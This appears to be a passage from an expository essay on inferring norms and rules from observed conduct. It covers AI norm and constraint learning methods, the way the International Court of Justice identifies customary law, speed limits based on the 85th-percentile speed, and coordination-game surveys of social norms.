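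Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, infer norms from demonstrations in a simulated supermarket. If shoppers take only one action in a given spot, the learner treats that action as obligatory. If they take several, it treats them all as permitted. It treats every other action as forbidden. After 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a basket, it had an "obligatory" action for 278 of the 349 squares where it might have to make a choice. It then completed the task nearly every time from the start of training and broke no norms. An ordinary reinforcement learner could commit more than 50 violations in one early episode of the full shopping task.

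This helps a robot avoid violating norms but describes the norms poorly, since no shop requires customers to walk north past the cheese. From two full shopping trips, the method inferred that shoppers must get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave. But the simulation penalised leaving with unpaid food, so a customer who bought nothing would have done nothing wrong. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an inferred obligation may just be the best action.

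### Constraints on a known goal

An observer who knows how much each route is worth to an agent can tell a forbidden short cut from a slow road. Inverse constraint learning relies on this. As *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines it, the task is to find the constraint that an expert satisfies while she maximises a known reward function. A computer alternates between two steps:

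1. It finds the policy π that earns the most reward under its current guess at the constraint.
2. It changes the guess so as to forbid the states that π visits and the expert avoids.

The second step picks the constraint c that maximises J(π,c) − J(π_E,c), where J(π,c) is the total amount by which policy π breaks c, and π_E is the expert's policy.

For example, a courier takes 12 minutes to drive round a park, although a road through it would take 8. The computer's first policy goes through the park, so the computer infers that this road is off limits. It infers nothing about a third road that would take 20 minutes, whereas Oren and Meneguzzi's method would list both unused roads as possible prohibitions. If the courier goes round the park because she likes the view, the computer will wrongly infer that the road through it is prohibited.

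A learner will miss good options if it forbids everything the expert did not do, but if it forbids very little, it may break constraints it has not discovered. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) addresses this trade-off with an algorithm that scores each action on its expected reward and the apparent safety of the state.

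Experts sometimes break constraints too. In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Arie Glazier and colleagues (2022) let the learner infer penalties as well as outright bans. If a driver keeps to the speed limit except in an emergency, the learner can then estimate roughly how much weight she gives the limit. But it cannot tell from that estimate whether she respects the law or dislikes driving fast.

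*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) allows for exceptions to learned rules. The program writes the constraints it learns as readable logical rules, and a simulated car learned to stay on the road and to enter junctions only on a green light. Deane and Ray then showed it drivers who left the road to get round a pothole. A car that treated staying on the road as an absolute rule could not have passed. Symplex added a rule against driving into the pothole, with a larger penalty than the one for leaving the road, so the car drove round the pothole and continued to its goal.

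Symplex gives larger penalties to newer rules, which worked here because the exception came second. If it had encountered the pothole first, it would presumably have ranked the rules the other way round. The program also assumes that its demonstrators act correctly. If they had left the road to overtake a queue, it could not have recognised this as a breach.

### Punishments in a restaurant

Punishments can draw attention to a norm that people often break. In *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies* (2010), Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues built an algorithm that starts from violation signals, which are reactions such as shouting at or shaming someone. They assume the learner can recognise these signals before it knows any norms.

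It is fairly easy to learn a prohibition this way, because the forbidden act comes shortly before the punishment. Obligations are harder, since people get punished for something they did not do. In a simulated restaurant, a newcomer sees a waiter shout at a customer who has ordered, eaten, paid and left. To find out what was missing, the newcomer does the following:

1. It collects recent episodes, each containing the events between one customer and one waiter.
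2. It separates the episodes that contain a punishment from those that do not.
3. It finds the sequences that recur in the punished episodes, such as "pay, leave".
4. It looks for the same sequences in the unpunished episodes and notes what else happened. If customers who escaped punishment paid, tipped and left, tipping after paying becomes a candidate obligation.
5. It asks a nearby agent whether the candidate really is a norm.

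The last step is necessary because several candidates often fit equally well. For instance, "pay, tip, leave" and "eat, pay, tip, leave" may both occur in every relevant episode. Savarimuthu and colleagues prefer this step to asking for a list of norms at the outset, because the list might be long and a newcomer with no evidence would be easier to deceive. The neighbour could still lie, so they suggest asking several agents, or leaving without a tip to see what happens.

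The simulation had 25 customers who tipped, 21 who did not and 4 waiters, so there were many violations to learn from. The agents learned the tipping norm and could also drop or revise norms as conditions changed. If every customer had tipped, the waiters would have had no reason to shout, and the newcomer would not have learned the norm.

### Weighing compliance against punishment

Most groups fall somewhere between perfect obedience and constant misconduct. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, combine both kinds of evidence. Their learner keeps odds for each candidate norm n, compared with the hypothesis that there are no norms at all. After each observed path, it calculates

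new odds = old odds × P(path | n)/P(path | no norms) × P(signals | n)/P(signals | no norms).

To find the probability of a path, the learner assumes that an agent decides to comply with probability p. If she complies, she chooses at random among the plans that break no norm. Otherwise, she chooses at random among all plans. For the signals, the learner assumes that bystanders notice 99% of violations and punish 99% of those they notice. It also assumes a 1% chance at every step that someone punishes the agent for an unrelated reason.

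Suppose four equally good routes lead to Paris, and one passes through London. Without a norm, a traveller takes any given route with probability 0.25. If a norm forbids London and p = 0.99, she takes a given permitted route with probability 0.99/3 + 0.01/4 = 0.3325. Each trip that avoids London therefore multiplies the odds by 0.3325/0.25 = 1.33. The other factors follow in the same way:

| What the learner sees | Factor if p = 0.99 | Factor if p = 0.7 |
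|---|---|---|
| Traveller avoids London | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| Traveller passes through London and someone punishes her | 0.98 | 29 |
| Traveller passes through London and nobody reacts | 0.0002 | 0.006 |

If nearly everyone complies, a punished trip through London barely changes the odds that the norm exists, because the trip is strong evidence against the norm and the punishment is about equally strong evidence for it. If violations are common, the trip is weaker evidence against the norm, and the punishment outweighs it. The method also corrects the main fault of simple counting, since with ten routes, each trip that avoided London would multiply the odds by only 1.11.

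Some norms remain impossible to tell apart. If every route passes through London or Amsterdam but not both, "never pass through London" and "always pass through Amsterdam" allow the same trips.

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random network of 35 places with seven norms. The candidates required or forbade visiting a place at all, visiting it straight after another place, or visiting it at any later point. The learner acted on the highest-ranked candidates, usually 18 of them. Precision is the percentage of its own paths that complied with the true norms, and recall is the percentage of the compliant paths that it recognised as open to it. The averages after 20 observations were:

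| Rate of violations | Bayesian method: precision / recall | Learning from punishments: precision / recall | Counting avoided routes: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 / 96 | 45 / 5 | 0 / 0 |
| 30% | 67 / 85 | 5 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| 60% | 62 / 81 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 100% | 57 / 74 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The older methods did so badly because they inferred too many norms and rejected permissible paths. The test conditions somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, since the simulated agents chose their paths in the way it assumed and Cranefield and colleagues wrote the norms in the language it uses. They also set the threshold for the counting method at 0.5, which keeps a prohibition even if agents break it nearly twice as often as they obey it.

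The Bayesian learner was still far from reliable, since about a third of its own paths broke a norm. Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2015) reported better results in a summary of the work under the same title. With almost 2,000 candidate norms, the learner's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.95 at best, but the averages in the first row of the table correspond to an F1 score of about 0.77.

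### Norms that depend on the past

Whether a nurse may treat a patient depends on whether the patient has agreed, possibly hours earlier. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, express norms like this in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. Gp means that p is true now and always will be, Xp that p is true at the next step, and p U q that p stays true until q becomes true.

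They measure how badly an agent broke a norm by the steps one would have to delete from the record for the norm to hold. If N is a set of deleted steps, the violation cost is

Viol = min Σ βᵗ, summing over the steps t in N,

where the minimum runs over every N whose removal leaves a record that satisfies the norm. Suppose the norm is "always keep off the grass", and a walker is on the grass at steps 2 and 3. With β = 0.9, the cost is 0.81 + 0.73 = 1.54.

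Their program looks for short norms that the agent obeys much better than chance. It measures obedience by subtracting the violation cost of random behaviour from that of the observed behaviour. A code that permits everything scores zero, because random behaviour satisfies it as well as the agent's does, and this solves one problem with preferring simple codes.

Kasenberg and colleagues then tested inverse reinforcement learning on a task that they thought it could not learn. A robot should care for a patient if and only if the patient's last signal was consent. At each step, the patient gives consent with probability 0.1 and withdraws it with probability 0.1. The state records any signal given at that step and whether the robot has just provided care, but not which signal came last. In each of 500 trials, a robot that knew the norm gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. A second robot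 used Ng and Russell's approach to learn a reward function from these demonstrations, and in every trial it did the wrong thing on 30% to 70% of steps.

Designers could add the last signal to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that this would require knowing in advance what each norm requires a robot to remember, which is close to knowing the norm. Recording the robot's entire history would avoid this problem, but the robot would never be in the same state twice, so it could not learn from experience. A program could instead work out what to remember as it learns. Kasenberg and colleagues point out that norm inference does this, because each candidate formula comes with a small state machine that tracks the facts needed to check it.

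This is a good reply, but the experiment does not support it well. The state records whether the robot has just given care, so a robot with no other memory could obey perfectly by following each new signal and otherwise repeating its last action. A reward that depended on both the state and the action could produce this policy, but the experiment's learner could only attach a fixed reward to each of the six states. The robot's choices do not affect the patient's signals, so such rewards make the same action best in every state, and a robot that always gives care will be wrong about half the time. Memory would matter if the state left out the robot's last action, or if the robot could act wrongly by accident, since repeating its last action would then prolong the mistake.

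Kasenberg and colleagues also did not run norm inference on this task. They say it could find the norm in principle but would take a long time. *ILCL* (2025) addresses the same problem for constraint learning. It infers temporal constraints from demonstrations, and the researchers tested whether the constraints carried over to new, randomly generated environments.

In a final experiment, Kasenberg and colleagues applied norm inference to agents that followed no norms. The agents moved around a small grid to collect randomly placed rewards. In many of the 50 trials, a learner that obeyed the inferred "norms" earned nearly as much as the agents did. Kasenberg and colleagues consider this an advantage, because treating an agent as if it followed rules can help predict what it will do. But the method could mislead an observer who wants to know whether a norm exists, because it can find one where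 there is none.

### Private rewards and shared norms

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) try to separate what each agent wants from what the group requires. Their model, a norm-augmented Markov game, extends the Markov decision process to several agents, each with its own reward function Rᵢ. A norm ν is a function that maps an agent's history to 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. Each agent assumes that everyone follows the same norms at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time, but does not initially know what those norms are.

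Agents in the model may also dislike breaking norms. If agent i's cost for violating ν is Cᵢ(ν), it maximises

Rᵢ − Σ P(ν) Cᵢ(ν) ν(h),

where P(ν) is its current belief that the norm exists and h is the history. (This is a simplified form, which treats the norms separately.)

The learner assumes that others are Boltzmann-rational. Suppose an agent passes an apple on someone else's land, and taking it is worth 2 more than leaving it. With η = 1, the agent leaves the apple with probability 0.12 if there is no norm. If there is a norm, and breaking it lowers the value of taking the apple by 4, leaving it is better by 2 and has probability 0.88. Seeing the agent walk past multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.88/0.12, or about 7.4. If the agent had no use for the apple, the factor would be only about 2. Seeing the agent take a tempting apple divides the odds by 7.4, so one violation makes the learner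 less confident in the norm but does not rule it out.

Oldenburg and Tan tested the model in a simulated orchard beside a river. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and agents have territories and visible roles, such as farmer and cleaner. Three experienced agents followed five norms, one of which was that a cleaner must clean the river once it is more than 30% polluted. A newcomer considered 68 possible norms and learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits by trial and error have needed millions of steps.

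The newcomer did not learn that farmers must pay cleaners. It gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed. At the end it firmly believed in 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. One false norm forbade moving when the river was more than 55% polluted. Regular cleaning kept pollution below that level, so nobody ever moved under those conditions. Other errors came from overlapping norms, because the newcomer judged each norm separately and could accept near-duplicates.

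With all five norms in force, agents in the simulation collected more total reward, and fewer fields dried up. Oldenburg and Tan then gave the agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer. A prohibition on picking apples where few were left persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations often disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps.

They suggest two reasons. The obligation applied only to cleaners, so a young cleaner had just one other agent to learn from. The agents also reconsidered which norms to follow every 10 steps, so a cleaner might stop cleaning the river halfway through. Anyone watching would then have less reason to believe that cleaning was obligatory.

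### When the norms are not shared

Oldenburg and Tan did not test a population whose groups have different norms, but the apple example shows how the learner could go wrong in one. Suppose 60 of 100 agents belong to a group whose norm forbids taking a tempting apple, so they leave it, and the other 40 take it because their group has no such norm. The learner multiplies the odds that the norm binds everyone by 7.4 for each agent who leaves the apple, and divides them by 7.4 for each agent who takes it. The odds rise by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, so the learner treats it as practically certain that the norm binds everyone. If the groups were equal in size, the evidence would cancel out, and a learner that started with a low probability for the norm would end with the same low probability.

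A learner could avoid this error if the groups looked different and its candidate norms could refer to the difference, as the cleaner's duty refers to a role. If the groups looked the same, the learner would have to discover them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists this problem among its research questions about norm detection, along with whether a learner can adapt to drifting norms without starting again.

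Oldenburg and Tan ran an experiment that began with no norms. Three learners each assumed that the others were following shared norms, and tried out the ones they thought they had noticed. Each took the others' attempts as evidence, and over time they came to agree. Acting on the assumption had made it partly true, though many of the resulting norms served no purpose. This may help explain how pointless customs arise among people, but it also means that a machine that joins a group can create the norms it believes it is discovering.

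### How people learn norms

People can learn a rule from a few examples of others breaking it. In *Rational learners and moral rules*, Shaun Nichols and colleagues (2016) explain this by the "size principle", under which examples favour the narrowest rule that covers them all. Suppose a school has a rule about toys on shelves. It might forbid only putting toys there, or it might also forbid leaving toys that someone else has put there. Suppose also that there are 10 possible violations of the narrow rule, and that the broad rule covers those and 10 more. If a newcomer hears of five violations, all by children who put toys on the shelf, each example has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. The five examples together therefore favour the narrow rule by 2⁵, or 32 to 1.

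In their experiments, adults who saw only violations of this active kind tended to infer the narrow rule, while those whose examples included a failure to act tended to infer the broad one. Nichols and colleagues argue that children could learn the moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it in the same way, without being born with it. This inference is sound only if the examples are a fair sample of the violations. Adults may scold children more often for what they do than for what they fail to do, because actions are easier to notice, and a child who did not account for this would infer too narrow a rule.

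Children also infer norms when nobody has broken or enforced one. In *So It Is, So It Shall Be* (2017), Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho told participants about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who did harmless things differently, such as eating different berries. Children aged 4 to 13 tended to disapprove of a Hibble who ate the Glerks' kind of berry, although the disapproval weakened with age. Young children make much the same mistake as algorithms that treat every regularity as a rule. The mistake may be sensible for someone new to a society, if breaking a real norm has worse consequences than obeying an imaginary one.

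Language models, however, seem to learn more from violations than from compliance. *NormGym* (2026) tests how agents built on these models learn norms by interacting with others. The agents' beliefs improved most after they broke a norm themselves, less after they saw someone else break one, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. One model kept a false belief through 173 compliant moves that contradicted it, and gave it up only after its own violation. In the London example, by comparison, just 17 trips that avoided the city would multiply the odds of a norm by more than 100.

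The models learned mostly early on. They kept breaking norms afterwards, which gave them plenty of further evidence that they did not use. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching and their own experience. This comparison is rough because it sets measured changes in the models' beliefs against people's own accounts of how they learned.

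## How courts infer legal rules from conduct that breaks them

Much of the law between states is unwritten. States have no common legislature, so a court that applies customary international law has to infer the rules from what states do and say, even though states sometimes break rules they accept. The court faces much the same problem as the observer at the stop sign, but it usually has better evidence because governments explain their actions.

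The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) set out the procedure in 16 short conclusions. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts, and its conclusions do not bind courts. Its *Identification of customary international law* (2018) collects comments on an earlier draft, including complaints from New Zealand and the United States that parts of it went beyond existing law. But most of the text follows past judgments closely. Of those judgments, the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986) deals most directly with violations. In it, the UN's main court upheld a rule against intervention even though states often intervened.

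### Two separate inquiries

According to the International Law Commission, a customary rule exists only if states generally follow a practice and accept it as law (*opinio juris*). They must act with a sense of legal right or obligation; courtesy, convenience or political calculation is not enough. For example, governments roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but nobody thinks the law requires it. Hart drew a similar distinction between habits and rules.

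A court has to look for evidence of each element and may not infer acceptance from the practice alone:

| Inquiry | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| Is there a general practice? | Military operations, seizures of property, diplomatic acts, legislation, decisions of national courts, deliberate inaction |
| Do states accept it as law? | Official statements about what the law requires or permits, protests that call another state's conduct unlawful, government legal opinions, treaty provisions, the reasons national courts give |

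One document can provide evidence of both practice and acceptance. If a national court dismisses a claim against a foreign government, the dismissal is practice, and any explanation by the judges that international law required it is evidence of acceptance.

Even perfectly regular conduct may fail the second test. Portugal once held enclaves surrounded by Indian territory and claimed a right to send armed forces across that territory, arguing that the British and later the Indian authorities had always given permission. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1960, reasoning that a state that has to ask permission is not exercising a right.

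The *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment of 1969 shows how much evidence the second inquiry can require. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany along lines equally distant from the neighbouring coasts. A 1958 treaty contained this method, but West Germany had not ratified it, so the other two argued that the method had become custom. They cited about fifteen boundaries drawn this way. The Court rejected the argument because these boundaries did not show that the states which drew them felt bound by a customary rule. More than half of those states had joined the treaty or soon would, so they were presumably applying it, and the others might have found the method convenient.

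The Commission adds that a practice is more likely to reflect acceptance of a legal rule if it burdens a state or goes against its clear interests, just as stopping at a sign is better evidence of a rule when the driver is in a hurry.

### Inconsistent practice and inaction

The International Law Commission requires a practice to be widespread, representative and consistent, but sets no minimum number of states or percentage of cases. Some contradictions are tolerable, but if there are so many that no pattern emerges, there is no rule. In 1950 the International Court of Justice found no pattern in Latin American states' practice of sheltering political fugitives in their embassies. The states' conduct and official views had fluctuated too much, and political expediency had influenced them too often.

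A single state can also contradict itself. In one case the Greek supreme court held that a foreign state had no immunity from claims over what its armed forces did in wartime. Greece's government refused to enforce the judgment, a special supreme court took the opposite view, and the first court later changed its position. In 2012 the International Court of Justice considered all of this together and concluded that Greek practice as a whole supported immunity, the opposite of what an observer would have inferred from the first decision alone.

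Inaction is harder to interpret. It counts as practice only if it is deliberate, and even then the reason matters. After a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship in 1926, Turkey prosecuted a French officer. France argued that states in Turkey's position had usually left such prosecutions to the country whose flag the accused's ship flew. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, answered that this showed only that states had often not prosecuted. To establish a custom, France had to show that they had refrained because they felt obliged to.

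A state's silence about other states' conduct can be evidence that it accepts the conduct as lawful, but the Commission sets two conditions. The circumstances must have called for a reaction, usually because the conduct harmed the silent state's interests. The state must also have known about the conduct and had the time and ability to respond. These conditions would also help in the stop sign example, because silence is not evidence about the norm when a driver is on an empty road at night and nobody is there to object.

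### The Nicaragua judgment

In the early 1980s the United States financed and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and people paid by the United States mined Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua sued in the International Court of Justice. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction on a condition that prevented the judges from applying the UN Charter, so they had to decide much of the case under customary law. Both countries agreed that customary law restricted the use of force and intervention, but the Court held that it still had to confirm the rules in the practice of states.

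In paragraph 186, the judges required states' conduct to be generally, not perfectly, consistent with the rule, and required that states had generally treated departures from it as breaches, not as signs of a new rule. They added that if a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by appealing to an exception within the rule, its defence confirms the rule, whether or not the exception applies. Similarly, a driver who tells a police officer that her brakes failed has accepted that she was supposed to stop.

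Paragraphs 202 to 209 apply this approach to intervention. The Court conceded that breaches of the principle were "not infrequent" and that several states had recently helped rebels against foreign governments. There were two ways to read this record. The states might have been breaking the old rule, or they might have been acting on a new right to support an opposition whose cause seemed worthy. Their actions could be identical in either case, so the Court looked at the reasons they gave:

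| Explanation for intervening | What the Court inferred from explanations of this kind |
|---|---|
| An accepted exception, such as self-defence | The state accepts the existing rule |
| A new right to intervene | The law may change, if other states share the claim |
| Political reasons, such as the other government's ideology | The state had a motive but made no claim about the law |

American officials had sometimes justified interventions by a country's domestic policies, ideology, level of armaments or foreign policy. The Court classified these as statements of policy rather than law. When the United States made its legal case for its conduct towards Nicaragua, it relied only on collective self-defence, saying it was helping El Salvador and other neighbours resist Nicaraguan attacks. It did not claim a right to help rebels because their cause was good, and neither did Nicaragua, although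 it sympathised openly with the rebels in El Salvador. The Court said it had no authority to attribute to states legal views they had not put forward, and concluded that no such right existed. It also rejected the plea of self-defence and ruled against the United States.

The Court also treated an omission by American diplomats as evidence that the United States had accepted the principle of non-intervention as law. In 1965 the United States voted for a UN resolution against intervention but called it a statement of political intention, not of law. When the General Assembly adopted a declaration in 1970 that repeated the resolution's essentials, the American representative made no such reservation.

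It is sensible to treat a state's excuse for breaking a rule as confirming the rule, but this makes the rule very hard to overturn. A government that wants to intervene will usually prefer a familiar excuse to a claim that the law has changed, since other states are more likely to tolerate the excuse. If every excuse confirmed the rule and nothing counted against it, no amount of misconduct could show that the rule was gone, just as any traffic code fits any driver's behaviour if she may break it without limit. The requirement that states' conduct be generally consistent with the rule is meant to prevent this, but the Court did not say how many interventions would be too many, and it did not count them.

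### How a new rule can begin

The definition of *opinio juris* seems circular. If a practice becomes law only when states follow it because they believe it is already law, the first state to hold this belief must be wrong, and well-informed states could never create customary law.

One reply is that the early believers are mistaken, but their belief becomes true once enough states share it. Oldenburg and Tan's simulated learners similarly created norms by assuming the norms already existed. This is possible, but it would be odd if law could develop only through mistakes about what the law is.

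A better reply is that the first state to act is proposing a rule. In 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the seabed off the American coast for the United States, although no settled rule gave coastal states such a right. Other governments made similar claims, and within a generation the right was well established. Truman only needed to make a claim that other states could accept or reject, and he could do that without believing that the rule already existed. The International Court of Justice allowed for this in 1986 when it wrote that reliance on a novel right could help to change custom if other states shared it in principle.

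The International Law Commission largely avoids the problem by explaining how to identify rules, not how they arise. This is reasonable for a judge deciding a case after a rule has formed, but less helpful while the rule is still forming, when some states are asserting a right and others have not yet responded.

### Powerful states and insincere statements

The International Law Commission gives particular attention to the practice of "specially affected" states, an idea it takes from the *North Sea* judgment. A court could hardly identify a rule about shipping, for example, without looking at the practice of coastal states and states with merchant fleets. In its comments to the Commission, the United States said the practice of specially affected states should meet the same high standard of uniformity as practice in general, which would make it difficult to establish a rule that those states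 did not follow.

The Commission warns that "specially affected" does not mean powerful, but powerful states are often specially affected. A country with a large navy and many foreign investments will have some practice on most questions. It can also afford lawyers to publish its views and protest against those of other states. A small state may stay silent because it lacks the staff to respond or fears losing aid. The Commission's conditions on silence should protect such a state if the judges know why it said nothing.

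Official statements raise a different problem, because governments can vote for a principle they do not intend to follow. The International Court of Justice found one test of sincerity in the UN Charter, which requires a state that uses force in self-defence to report this to the Security Council immediately. The Court held that customary law contains no such duty, but that a missing report could suggest that the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence.

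An insincere excuse can still be evidence of a customary rule, because such a rule depends on what states publicly accept. A government that invokes self-defence in bad faith has still told other states that it needs an excuse. But an excuse is weak evidence if governments would often offer one even without a rule. Suppose they give a legal excuse for 90% of interventions when a rule forbids them, and for 60% when no rule does, because voters at home like to hear one. Each excuse then multiplies the odds that a rule exists by only 1.5, or by less if governments copy their excuses from each other.

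### Surveying practice or asserting rules

The legal scholar Stefan Talmon argued in 2015 that the International Court of Justice mostly asserts customary rules rather than deriving them from a survey of practice. The Nicaragua judgment gives him some support. The court wrote that "established and substantial practice" backed the principle of non-intervention, but it listed no occasions on which states had refrained from intervening, and it cited far more declarations and resolutions than conduct. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody records when governments decide not to invade. The International Law Commission accepts that judges may start from a text that expresses a widespread legal conviction, but they must then look for matching practice.

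The same criticism applies to the Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The International Court of Justice found that custom requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate, and reached this conclusion mainly from earlier decisions:

1. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal, ruling on fumes from a Canadian smelter, held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury in another.
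2. In 1949 the Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights.
3. In 1996 it extended the idea to the environment, including areas beyond any state's control.
4. In 2010 it held that states must use all the means at their disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment.
5. In 2025 it reasoned that the climate is part of the environment, so the duty covers it too.

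Participants generally agreed that states had a duty to prevent environmental harm, but some argued that it covered only direct harm across a border. The Court answered them by quoting its 1996 opinion and did not examine how states had treated their own emissions. For a second duty, to cooperate in protecting the environment, it cited the UN Charter, several declarations and treaties, and "the related practice of States", but it did not describe that practice.

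*The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation* (Mayer, 2026) describes the reasoning about prevention as deduction from more general obligations in earlier cases. A commentary on the public law website Verfassungsblog welcomes the opinion for clarifying existing obligations, and contrasts it with earlier rulings that weighed practice and *opinio juris* carefully. The Commission permits some deduction, with caution, when the general rule itself rests on accepted practice.

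That defence works better for the general duty than for its extension to the climate, which was the point in dispute. A survey of state conduct would have been hard to interpret. Every state emits greenhouse gases, but this alone does not breach the duty, which requires appropriate efforts rather than success. Many states have cut their emissions, but most belong to the climate treaties, and by the reasoning of the *North Sea* judgment they may only have been doing what those treaties required. The Court may well have been right about the law, but its opinion is poor evidence that judges can infer such a duty from behaviour.

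### Speed limits based on drivers' speeds

American traffic engineers have long used drivers' conduct as the standard for setting speed limits. They measure how fast people drive when free to choose their own speed, find the 85th percentile, which is the speed that 85% of drivers do not exceed, and set the limit near it. If the limit on a road is 35 miles an hour and the 85th percentile is 44, the engineers would consider raising the limit to 45, even though most of the drivers may be speeding. A court following the Nicaragua judgment would first ask whether the drivers treated 35 as the rule and made excuses when the police stopped them.

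The engineers are choosing a new rule, so they need not believe that the old one has lapsed. They reason that most drivers are sensible and can judge a road's curves, surface and visibility better than a legislature can. A limit that most people already obey also lets the police concentrate on the fastest few. A 1964 study by David Solomon added a safety argument by finding that cars on rural highways were least likely to crash at about the average speed or slightly above it.

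The procedure in effect treats 15% of drivers as going too fast, whatever speeds they choose. If everyone drove ten miles an hour faster, the recommended limit would rise by ten and the number of offenders would stay the same. Critics point out that this can happen gradually, because drivers tend to speed up a little after a limit rises, and the next survey may then justify a further increase. Drivers also bear little of the danger they create for people on foot, so their speeds are a poor guide to what is safe on a city street. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents for the US government, found no strong evidence that the 85th-percentile speed has the fewest crashes on every kind of road.

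Federal guidance has since moved away from the procedure. The 2009 edition of the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the national standard for signs and road markings, advised engineers to set limits within five miles an hour of the 85th-percentile speed. The December 2023 edition lists that speed as one factor, along with crash records, land use, road design and the presence of cyclists. It advises against using the 85th-percentile speed on urban and suburban main roads without considering the other factors. If drivers go well above the limit on a road whose surroundings do not justify a higher limit, engineers should consider redesigning the road or asking for more enforcement.

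## Asking people for judgements instead of watching their choices

A driver who does 44 miles an hour where the limit is 35 may still think that 35 is the right limit. Traffic engineers cannot learn this from her speed, but they could ask her. People's answers are often better evidence of what they think should be done than their conduct is. But answers are unreliable in their own ways, because people answer carelessly, judge things they have not fully seen, and say what they think the questioner wants to hear.

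Researchers mostly collect judgements in four ways:

- In a survey, a person says what she thinks of an action, a rule or an outcome. An honest answer, given after some thought, is evidence of her considered judgement.
- In a pairwise comparison, she sees two outcomes and says which is better. Developers of language models use answers like these to train their systems.
- In a correction, she takes over from a machine that is doing badly. This suggests that she wanted something other than what the machine was doing, but not that her own action was the best one.
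- In a coordination game, she predicts how other people will rate an action and earns money if she is right. Her answer shows what she thinks the group approves of.

Someone who judges an outcome usually doesn't have to experience it. The woman at the canteen can say that salad is the better lunch without having to resist the cake. But she also loses nothing by giving a wrong answer, so she has little reason to think hard or be candid.

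### Paying people to match each other's ratings

*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) describes a method that ties payment to people's answers about norms. Participants read about a situation and rate each possible action from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. They earn a bonus if their rating matches the one most other participants gave. Someone who sees nothing wrong with selfishness, but knows that others disapprove of it, is therefore more likely to earn the bonus by rating selfish actions as inappropriate.

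They tried this on the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money and the other has to accept the result. In the standard version, the dictator starts with all $10. In a "bully" version, each player starts with $5, and the dictator can give money or take it. She can end up with the whole $10 in both, so if she cared only about the final amounts, she would behave the same way. But participants thought it was worse to end up with everything by taking the other player's money than by keeping money she started with.

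Krupka and Weber assume that a dictator weighs money against appropriateness, so that the value of an action a is

U(a) = money(a) + γ N(a),

where N(a) is the average rating and γ is how much she cares about it. Suppose ratings run from −1 to 1, γ is 4, and an equal split has a rating of 0.7 in both versions. It is then worth 5 + 2.8 = 7.8 to her. If keeping everything has a rating of −0.5 in the standard game, it is worth 10 − 2 = 8, and she keeps the money. If the rating falls to −0.9 in the bully game, keeping everything is worth only 6.4, and she splits it.

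The ratings predicted how behaviour changed across several versions of the game, both in a new experiment and in earlier published ones. Most theories of why people share did not account for these changes. The weights on money and on appropriateness stayed fairly constant between experiments, so ratings for a new version can help predict what people will do in it. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that affects behaviour, at least in laboratory games. It does not show that most people do what they rate as appropriate, since a dictator in the model may still take the money.

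Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people gave much the same ratings, although dictators might be expected to be more lenient about selfishness. Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, raise a different worry, that participants might match each other by picking whatever answer stands out, whether or not it reflects a norm.

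The game could have helped Feest find out whether the "living law" of Berkeley permitted rolling stops. But suppose most drivers privately thought rolling stops were fine and wrongly believed that everyone else disapproved. They would all have earned the bonus by reporting disapproval. The result would have shown the standard that drivers thought they faced, and Feest would have needed an anonymous survey to discover that few of them held it.

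### What Twitter users clicked on and what they wanted

Many websites treat clicks, likes and replies as signs of what their users want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected with a timeline that showed the newest tweets first, and asked users about both.

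The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it selected, but this does not show that they disliked the ranking as a whole.

Suppose a woman replies to 6 of every 100 angry tweets she sees and to 2 of every 100 calm ones. An observer who treats a reply as a choice in favour of a tweet will infer that she likes anger and show her more of the angry ones. That inference could be wrong, because she may be replying to object, or because anger is hard to ignore.

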